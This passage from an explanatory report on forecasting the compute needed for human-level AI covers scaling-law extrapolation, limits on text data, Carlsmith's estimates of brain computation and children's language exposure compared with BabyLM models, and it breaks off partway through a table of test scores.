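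Suppose E is the true entropy of human text, the unpredictability that no model could remove. Then the gap between a model's loss and E is the average evidence, in nats, that each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a human wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence has to reach odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The judge is wrong one time in ten, so the average net evidence for the right answer at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. An ideal judge therefore reads about 1.76/gap tokens on average.

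The corrected fit puts Chinchilla's gap at about 0.157 nats, so an ideal judge needs only 11 tokens to recognise it. People are much less perceptive, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this figure by a "slowdown" factor to estimate how many tokens a human expert would need.

They apply this to scientific research, using the writing of papers as a stand-in. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its inputs from polls of Epoch's own staff. Its 80 percent range for the required passage length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and its median for the slowdown is 53.

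If the passage is 21,000 tokens long, near the middle of that range, and the slowdown is 53, the model has to withstand an ideal judge for about 400 tokens. Its gap can then be at most 0.0044 nats, about 1/35 of Chinchilla's. Under the corrected scaling law, reaching that gap requires 3e32 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs.

| Passage length (tokens) | Slowdown | FLOP, original fit | FLOP, corrected fit | Training tokens, corrected fit |
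|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 290 | 2e26 | 1e25 | 6e12 |
| 5,600 | 53 | 1e31 | 2e29 | 6e14 |
| 5,600 | 10 | 6e35 | 2e33 | 6e16 |
| 21,000 | 53 | 6e34 | 3e32 | 2e16 |
| 222,000 | 53 | 2e41 | 2e38 | 1e19 |

The results vary so much because the gap closes slowly as compute grows. Under the corrected fit, halving the gap takes about 49 times as much compute, and a passage ten times as long takes about 400,000 times as much.

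In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett estimated that transformative AI would require 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022, and he considered 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound. He also thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting.

### Why it is an upper bound

A model that is indistinguishable from an expert has to be competent, so imitating people closely enough to fool an expert is one way to reach human-level performance. Competence doesn't require such imitation, since a superhuman Go program is easy to tell from a human player, and other approaches may take less compute. In the notation of the first section, the method estimates C(A) for imitation with 2022 training methods, and if the estimate is right, it is an upper bound on C*.

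Epoch AI calls this a "soft" upper bound and adjusts for it when forecasting. Its interactive model multiplies each estimate's distance from 1e25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 1e32 becomes 1e30. The staff did not base this fraction on a measurement. Combined with assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms, the model gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030.

### Testing the steps

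The calculation extends the scaling law far beyond the experiments behind it. Training Hoffmann and colleagues' largest experimental model on the most tokens they used for any model would have taken only about 5e22 FLOP, nearly ten orders of magnitude less than 3e32.

Even much shorter extrapolations are unreliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of training runs, looking for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the predictions differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, depending on the dataset. Part of this spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 percent. But better fitting doesn't always help. On an artificial dataset, two fits within 1 percent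 of the best gave predictions that differed by a factor of 75.

Uncertainty in E is an even bigger problem, because the whole method depends on a small difference from it. The corrected fit gives E a standard error of 0.03, about seven times the gap of 0.0044 that the model has to reach. Other experiments give quite different values. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports 1.35, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 1.6. That paper used different text, so its value needn't agree with Chinchilla's, but the result shows how loosely such experiments determine E.

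E is the loss that one family of models approaches as it grows. Another kind of model might do better, so E might also be higher than the true entropy of text. Suppose the true entropy is 0.03 nats below the fitted E. Even an infinitely large model of this family would have a gap of 0.03 nats, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would recognise it after about 3,100 tokens. That is shorter than an average paper, so no amount of compute would be enough, and the method would give no upper bound.

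The slowdown factor is mostly a guess, because nobody has good data on it. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure whether a person or a model wrote it, but nobody has run it at scale. In the table, reducing the slowdown from 290 to 10 for a single paper raises the corrected estimate from 1e25 to 2e33 FLOP. GPT-4 did not automate science, even though its training used more compute than the lower figure.

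Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* also found that plausible changes to the slowdown or the passage length led to very different forecasts. When its researchers ran a version of Epoch's code with the corrected scaling law, the predicted arrival of transformative AI moved earlier, as the table would suggest, since the correction reduces the compute in the worked example by a factor of about 200.

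Long passages raise further doubts. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the statistics of text stay the same throughout and that a long enough sample represents the whole. They acknowledge that this isn't true of language, where a word can depend on text arbitrarily far back. Scaling experiments also tend to use short contexts. Qin and colleagues, for example, trained their models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the resulting losses can't measure how well a model would use the first page of a 21,000-token paper.

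The loss is also an average, while a piece of research can depend on a few decisive steps. Suppose a proof of 5,600 tokens contains one such step, and the model gives the right continuation a probability of only one half. This adds 0.69 nats to the loss summed over the proof, or about 0.00012 per token, which is less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's gap. An ideal judge adds up all such evidence over the passage, but a human judge misses most of it. With a slowdown of 53, a passage at the threshold contains about 93 nats of evidence, which is enough for more than 130 steps of this kind. A slow judge's failure to spot the model is therefore good evidence that the text looks like competent research, but much weaker evidence that the research is competent.

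### The stock of text

The last column of the table points to a limit that compute alone can't remove, the supply of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens (3e14), with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The worked example needs about 2e16 tokens, roughly 75 times the central estimate. If people speak about 16,000 words a day, everyone alive together says that much in four or five months, but people record very little of what they say.

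If compute were unlimited, the model could be infinitely large and the term A/N^a would disappear. One pass through this stock of 3e14 tokens would then leave a data term of about 0.011 nats under the corrected fit. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 8,800 tokens to recognise the model, which is longer than an average paper but well short of 21,000 tokens. Under the original fit, the judge would need only 3,000.

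Training runs are already large enough for the stock of text to matter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of about 3e28 FLOP would use all 300 trillion tokens. That is 27 times the estimated compute for Astra, and training compute would reach it in about two years if it kept growing fivefold a year. Models trained on more tokens per parameter would exhaust the text sooner. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount of web text grows by only 3 percent a year.

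### Using compute in place of data

The simplest way to use more compute on the same text is to train on it for several epochs, or complete passes. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for about four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same total amount of new text. Gains remain useful until about 16 epochs and stop at about 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that, in the law the 2023 study fitted, repetition can't raise the effective amount of data above a fixed ceiling.

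Kim and colleagues asked how much further unlimited compute could go. They restricted themselves to 200 million tokens and tried several recipes:

- With ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse, because they overfitted, learning accidents of the training text that didn't carry over to new text. The best loss was 3.75.
- Weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, prevents much of this. With up to 30 times the usual amount, larger models kept improving. The fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.
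- Ensembles did better still. The researchers trained several models separately and combined their predictions. Extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models, the loss was 3.17.

The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the last result. Most of that gain doesn't depend on extrapolation, since an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models performed as well as the ordinary recipe does with 3.75 times as much data. The final system doesn't have to be large. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

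These levels are limits of particular recipes rather than of the data. An ensemble of three models beat 3.43, which had looked like the lowest loss a single model could reach, and a better recipe might beat 3.17. So the experiments give an upper bound on the data needed for a given loss, but they don't show how little data another learner could need.

It is unclear whether such savings continue at larger scales. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict a roughly constant advantage. If that advantage held for the entire stock of text, the judge in the earlier calculation would need about 16,000 tokens instead of 8,800 to recognise the best possible model. This is an improvement, but still fewer than the 21,000 tokens in the worked example.

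Qin and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with D + η × D', where D' is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of each relative to a new token. They found that η × D' approaches a ceiling as D' grows, and that this ceiling is a smaller multiple of the original dataset when the model and dataset are both larger. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, their fit implies that unlimited repetition makes the data worth at most about five times as much. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the limit is about 2.5 times.

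If the same fit held for all 300 trillion tokens, repetition would add only about 6 percent. This estimate extrapolates from datasets 10,000 times smaller, so it is too uncertain to count as a prediction. The two studies may also be compatible, because Qin and colleagues didn't use ensembles and trained models with at most 600 million parameters.

Paraphrases helped Qin and colleagues' smallest models more than repetition did, but their fit implies that paraphrasing is ineffective above about 7 billion parameters. Even where it works, some of the benefit may come from extra data, because the program that wrote the paraphrases was trained on other text and could have added information from it.

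Data savings can be larger when a model has already been trained on a lot of text. Kim and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the copies did slightly better on mathematics tests than one copy trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens. These token counts exclude the text used to train the original model.

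### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

All these calculations concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. They also let the finished model reason at length before it answers.

Reinforcement learning makes loss a less reliable guide to competence. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human. Measuring how well it imitated human players would have missed most of that progress. When a computer can check the results, as with many programs and mathematical proofs, a model can also generate its own training data, so the stock of human text no longer sets a fixed limit on the data available.

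A 10,000-token attempt at a task, graded pass or fail, provides at most one bit of information, while reading 10,000 tokens of text provides about 3,000 bits at the rate Finzi and colleagues estimated for the Pythia models. This is another reason to start from a pre-trained model. The compute that practice takes depends on the length of the tasks, which Cotra's model represents with its effective horizon length.

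Longer reasoning moves some of the compute from training to running. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution. With 300 independent attempts, the model has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it has a trillion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, those attempts take about 6e18 FLOP, a tiny fraction of its training compute. A billion such problems would take about 6e27 FLOP, several times the estimate for Astra's training. Without a reliable checker, extra attempts help much less, because something still has to pick out the right answer.

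Erdil expects the first human-level systems to make up for inferior algorithms by using more compute than a brain does, both in training and at run time. He points to a sudden jump in language models' mathematical performance when developers began to give them more compute at run time. Run-time use of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

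These methods don't invalidate an upper bound based on imitation, because an additional method can only lower the minimum requirement. GPT-6 Astra's final training run used about 300,000 times less compute than the 3e32 FLOP of the worked example, so if it counts as human-level, that bound was true but very loose. Lower bounds on pre-training are much easier to invalidate. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, although its final training run probably used less compute. To establish that human-level AI needs at least a given amount of pre-training, one would have to show that no combination of practice and longer reasoning could compensate for using less.

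## How much computation a brain performs

Scaling laws describe existing training methods. The human brain gives a separate way to estimate how much computation human-level work takes, because it does that work on about 20 watts and researchers can count its parts.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, estimated how many FLOP/s would let a computer do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software and enough memory. He wrote the report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He talked to more than 30 experts and used four methods. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus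 on the question.

### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to junctions called synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to spike. An average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has about 1e14 to 1e15.

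Carlsmith's main method assumes that processes inside a cell affect behaviour only through the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

The next number needed is how often neurons spike. Some can do so more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates used rates of that order. But electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, and spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second for each neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. His own estimate for the cortex was 0.16. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1, which gives:

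- at the low end, 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1e13 events per second;
- at the high end, 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 1e15 events per second.

In the simplest model, a spike changes the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition to compute. Low-precision arithmetic is probably enough, since most studies suggest that a synapse's strength holds only a few bits. Real synapses are more complicated. For example, the voltage changes gradually after a spike, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP for that alone. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, for a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

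A simulation also has to work out when each neuron spikes. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but the simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, even when no signal arrives. A simple model that adds up inputs and spikes at a threshold takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Both totals fall within the range.

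The computation that learning requires is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly what rule synapses follow when they change with experience. Carlsmith's best guess is that 1 to 100 FLOP per event covers learning too, because many of these changes are slow, and simple learning rules add little computation. He considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The brain also uses other signals, such as hormones that diffuse between cells, but most are slower and less precise. A cell that makes the hormone oxytocin, for instance, releases one packet of it every few seconds.

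The result depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation while idle. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would perform 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, and each could take several FLOP.

Earlier estimates differ mostly in assumptions like these. Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2e16. At one spike per second, the same method would give 1e14. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain in software at various levels of detail. Their figures range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons, through 1e18 for individual spiking neurons, to 1e43 for individual molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail would take between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s. Matching what a brain can do may take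 much less than emulating it, since a computer doesn't have to do it in the same way.

### What a single neuron can do

Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on dendrites, branching fibres that can combine nearby signals in complicated ways and produce their own spikes. The simple count leaves out this processing because it treats a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer simulation of one large cortical neuron would respond to random inputs. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted the response accurately, explaining 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage at the cell body. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, whose response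 to a signal depends on the cell's voltage, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculated the computation required from a 2020 preprint of the paper. The network's first layer takes input from 1,278 synapses over 35 milliseconds, which requires 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other layers require 3.4 million more. Repeating this every millisecond takes about 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 1e11 neurons, the total is 2e21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of his range.

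This total is probably a large overestimate. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are much smaller cells with few inputs. Counting only the cortex lowers the total to about 3e20 FLOP/s. The researchers also showed that a network of this size works, but they did not rule out a smaller one. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a specially designed model of only about 8,000 parameters. If each parameter takes two FLOP per millisecond, that model needs 1.6e7 FLOP/s, and a cortex of such neurons needs about 3e17. This is still slightly above Carlsmith's range, but about a thousand times lower than the estimate of 3e20.

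Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested a general reason why dendrites might add little computation. They branch like a tree, so the number of places where signals combine can't exceed the number of inputs. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying one threshold-like function takes about 1,010 FLOP, assuming the function takes ten. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, takes 1,120 FLOP. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold.

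Comparing the two models at a single moment weakens the argument. Carlsmith's low totals count computation only when spikes arrive. If the branches need updating every millisecond, even when no spikes arrive, a hundred branches could multiply the total by a hundred.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, teaching a living neuron a task that their seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that a neuron does as much useful computation as a large network. Needing a large network to predict a neuron's behaviour is weaker evidence, because a system can be hard to predict without being good at computing anything. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane can't be used as one.

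### Scaling up from machines that do part of the job

Another method takes the computing power of a machine that does the same job as some part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres connect the retina to the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre carries ten updates a second on edges or motion in one patch of the image. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that each update takes 100 calculations, which gives 1e9 calculations per second for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as heavy, so he estimated 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

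Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adjusts to changes in brightness and anticipates where moving objects will be. Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need far more computation than edge and motion detection, about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses, so the whole brain's total could be from 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats these figures as weak evidence, partly because the networks may be much bigger than necessary.

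Carlsmith also made an estimate from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, takes about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100, a guess at how much more computation people need to recognise more categories and cope better with unusual images. He then scales up to the whole brain by guessing that the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. The result is 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, and other guesses give results from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

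Carlsmith describes these inputs as "very made-up". A network that classifies images does something related to what the visual cortex does, but there may be no right answer to how much of the cortex it replaces. The estimate also depends on which task is chosen. Eric Drexler used a speech-recognition system that runs on 1e9 FLOP/s, assumed that the task takes more than a thousandth of the brain, and got about 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

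### The thermodynamic limit

The brain's energy supply limits how much it can compute. According to a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23. Erasure means that different starting states end up the same. For example, a machine that replaces 58 and 23 with their sum, 81, loses the information about which two numbers it added. Under the laws of physics that information can't vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as heat.

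At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules per bit.

Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, so the brain can erase at most 20 / 3e-21, or about 7e21 bits per second.

The equivalent number of FLOP/s depends on how many bits each operation erases. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result erases at least eight bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do at most about 1e21 such operations per second. Digital circuits also erase intermediate results. An efficient design for multiplying 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 1e19 per second.

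These limits apply to a computer that uses ordinary FLOP, which the brain may not do. In principle, a computation can avoid nearly all erasure by keeping enough information to run backwards. For example, a machine that adds 23 and 58 to get 81 can recover the 23 if it keeps the 58 along with the 81. Factoring a number also takes many steps but need not erase any information, since the number determines its prime factors. To turn the limit on erasure into a limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, Carlsmith must also assume that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average and that one FLOP can replace such a step.

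Most of the support for these assumptions comes from how much energy the brain's parts use. A typical spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times as much heat as the minimum for erasing one bit. Even a single molecule of ATP, which cells use as fuel, releases about 36 times the minimum. On 20 watts, the brain can use at most about 2e20 of these molecules per second. If every useful step uses at least one molecule, and one FLOP can replace each step, then 2e20 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. This argument barely depends on Landauer's principle, and Carlsmith finds it more convincing than the limit itself.

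The calculation applies only to the brain's power supply. A data centre can use millions of times as much power, and it needs to because chips use far more than Landauer's minimum energy for each FLOP. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, uses about a billion times the minimum.

### Communication capacity

Carlsmith's remaining method estimates the brain's computation from how much information it can move. Computers need a balance between communication and arithmetic, because processors sit idle if data reach them too slowly. If the same is true of brains, their communication capacity might indicate how much they compute.

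Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves about 1e9 bytes per second over long distances and 1e11 between nearby neurons. A V100 moves 3e11 bytes per second to and from other chips and 1e12 within its own memory system. Since the chip is faster on both measures, the brain's computing power might be no greater than the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. But if each synapse stores about one byte, it would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s to hold the brain's memory, which suggests that the brain's computing power is greater than one chip's.

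The research group AI Impacts compared brains with supercomputers. It treated each spike at a synapse as one step through a network and estimated that the brain takes 2e13 to 6e14 such steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP per comparable step. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
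| Counting signals | 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Counting signals | Beniaguev and colleagues' network for every neuron | 2e21 |
| Scaling up | Moravec's retina, with various scaling factors | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Scaling up | Networks that predict the retina's spikes | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Scaling up | Image recognition | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Thermodynamic limit | 20 watts at body temperature | 1e19 to 7e21 at most |
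| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 1e14 or less |
| Communication | Ratio measured in supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 |

Several methods give results near 1e15, but they aren't fully independent. For instance, the supercomputer comparison starts from the same count of spikes at synapses as the main method, so a mistake in the count would affect both. Carlsmith gives the main method the most weight, though he finds stronger arguments that its range is too high than that it is too low.

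### A lifetime of computation

Over 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s gives the same lifetime total as Erdil's figure, 1e24 FLOP. This total covers everything the brain does, including learning, because the brain has no separate training phase. The table compares lifetime totals across the range with the estimate of just under 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra's training.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Lifetime FLOP | GPT-6 Astra's training compared with a lifetime |
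|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 100,000 times as much |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 1,000 times as much |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 10 times as much |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | a thousandth as much |

Training GPT-3 took more compute than the low figure, and training Grok 4 took more than 1e26 FLOP. So if Carlsmith's main range is right, developers already have enough compute to train a system that learns as efficiently as a person. But if matching a brain took 1e21 FLOP/s, as in the last row, one lifetime would require more compute than any training run so far.

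A brain and a language model can use the same total computation differently. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 1e24 FLOP is enough to train a language model with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. A person who read without a break for 32 years would get through less than 5 billion tokens, roughly 400 times fewer. But the brain has at least 1e14 synapses, over a thousand times the model's parameter count. Nobody knows how to train a language model well with so many more parameters and so much less text.

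### The case for a brain-like learner

Some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, think the lifetime figure is still right for a machine that learns as the brain does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem, which learns from experience during an animal's life. Jacob Cannell argued in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, that the brain acquires most of its abilities through a general learning process rather than many specialised inborn programs.

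The argument from these views to a training budget has three steps:

1. An adult's abilities come from running the brain's learning algorithm for one lifetime.
2. People can work out that algorithm, or one about as good, and write it down.
3. Running it on a computer takes about as many operations as Carlsmith's estimates suggest.

If all three are true, training takes about 1e24 FLOP and one lifetime of experience. The compute that evolution used isn't included, because human designers replace evolution's search.

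Even then, training could take a long time. In a comment on *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a system that each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks or watching a show about baking. Existing training methods routinely combine what a model learns from many examples at once, but it isn't clear that a brain-like algorithm could merge the ten copies' memories and skills into one system without losing anything. Byrnes makes the most conservative assumption, which is that it couldn't.

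This assumption changes the duration of training but not the number of operations. A single copy running in real time would need 32 years. A computer that sustained 1e18 FLOP/s could run the copy a thousand times faster and finish in about 12 days, if it could move data quickly enough. The copy's experiences would also have to arrive a thousand times faster, which is easy with recorded video but impossible with conversations or a physical robot.

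Nobody has the algorithm, so step 2 is a prediction. Finding the algorithm could take more compute than using it. If researchers had to run 1,000 full lifetimes to find it, they would need about 1e27 FLOP, close to the estimate for Astra's training. A million lifetimes would take 1e30 FLOP. Small-scale tests could lower these totals.

Another reply is that newborns have inborn goals that guide their learning. The *Asterisk* article describes a 2016 proposal that the brain probably has many specific cost functions, built by evolution, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. A cost function is a measure of error or success that a learner tries to improve. If this is right, engineers who copied the cortex's general learning rule would also have to copy the inborn goals or find substitutes for them, because a system with the same rule but different goals might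 learn very little of use.

Both replies concern the compute needed to build the first such learner, not the compute needed to train one whose complete design is known. Cotra raises the lifetime figure before she uses it to forecast training compute. How much to raise it depends largely on how much of the learner's design people can work out without experiments that use a lot of compute.

### Why the brain's figure is not a minimum

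Like the lifetime total, an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is at best an upper bound on the compute that human-level AI requires. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares making such an estimate to counting the bricks in a bridge, when a better design might use far fewer.

A finished system could need much less computation to run than the brain performs, and the constraints on evolution are only one reason. Neurons are also noisy, and groups of them often do overlapping work, so a simulation of every neuron might include a lot of computation that a computer could skip.

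Counting the parts of a machine can also greatly overstate what it computes. A V100 has about 21 billion transistors and runs at around 1.5 billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and assumed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would conclude that matching it takes 3e19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, some 300,000 times less. Carlsmith's method could overstate the brain's computation in the same way, because it relies on counting events at synapses without an understanding of what they accomplish together.

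For some tasks, the brain is clearly inefficient. A person who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers uses the equivalent of about 3e17 FLOP, while a computer needs only one or a few. The gap is smaller for language. A model with 2.9 trillion parameters, the size that the 20-to-1 ratio gives for a training budget of 1e27 FLOP, needs about 2e13 FLOP/s to write four tokens a second. It could write about 40 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer before reaching 1e15 FLOP/s. If such a model does a job as well as a person, that job doesn't require 1e15 FLOP/s.

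The minimum computation needed for everything people can do might be closer to the brain's figure. Christiano expects that the brain performs some tasks almost as efficiently as possible while using a large share of its resources. A machine that matched people on those tasks would need a similar amount of computation, however little it needed for arithmetic. Vision and movement seem the most likely candidates, since evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve them. To turn this into a lower bound, someone would have to identify such a task and prove that no program can do it with fewer operations.

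## How much data a child needs, and what the genome adds

People become fluent after hearing far fewer words than any commercial language model is trained on. A machine that learned the way the brain does could presumably become fluent from as few. But a child also has senses, other people and a genome shaped by evolution, and it isn't obvious how much each contributes to fluency.

### What a child hears

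Researchers estimate how many words children hear by extrapolating from recorded samples. On that basis, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear up to about a million words a month, and about 100,000 in homes with little talk. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year. The table applies these rates to different ages.

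| Age | Words heard, low estimate | Words heard, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million | 60 million |
| 13 | 16 million | 160 million |
| 20 | 24 million | 240 million (400 million with heavy reading) |

By the age of five, after about 50 million words, children process sentence structure much as adults do, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

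In 2025, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. At three quarters of a word per token, Qwen3's data come to 27 trillion words, about 170,000 times the high estimate for a 13-year-old and 1.7 million times the low one. The gap has widened since Frank compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla and found a difference of three to five orders of magnitude. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, a person would take in about 1.1 trillion words in that time, and would need more than two million years to take in Qwen3's data.

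Part of the difference arises because Qwen3 covers 119 languages, along with computer code and a great deal of specialist knowledge that no child has. A fairer comparison is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and test it on things children can do.

### Training on child-sized data

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, does roughly this. Its Strict track allows 100 million words of training text and its Strict-Small track 10 million. Entrants may assemble their own text or use the organisers' corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version of that corpus, which had 29 million words from conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest from adult conversation.

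Children hear each sentence once, while most entrants train on the same text several times. Since 2025 the rules have capped total exposure, including repeats, at ten times the size of the corpus.

The best-known test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The winner of the 2024 round, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 percent. Pooling several people's judgments gives 96 percent, which Bazin and colleagues suggest may be the better standard.

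GPT-BERT has an advantage over children because it is trained partly to fill in missing words using the words that follow. Of the models Bazin and colleagues reviewed that only predict the next word, the best scored 75 percent after training on 100 million words. Scores are also lower on PoSH-Bench, a newer test of the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. A next-word model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent there but was barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't improve its results on questions.

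The 2026 round shows similar weaknesses outside grammar. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading Strict-Small entries from the public leaderboard of 8 September, including two of their own. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the top Strict-track score at the time on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge.

| Test | Training text | Score (percent) | Random guessing |
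|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, GPT-BERT (2024) | 100 million words | 86 | 50 |
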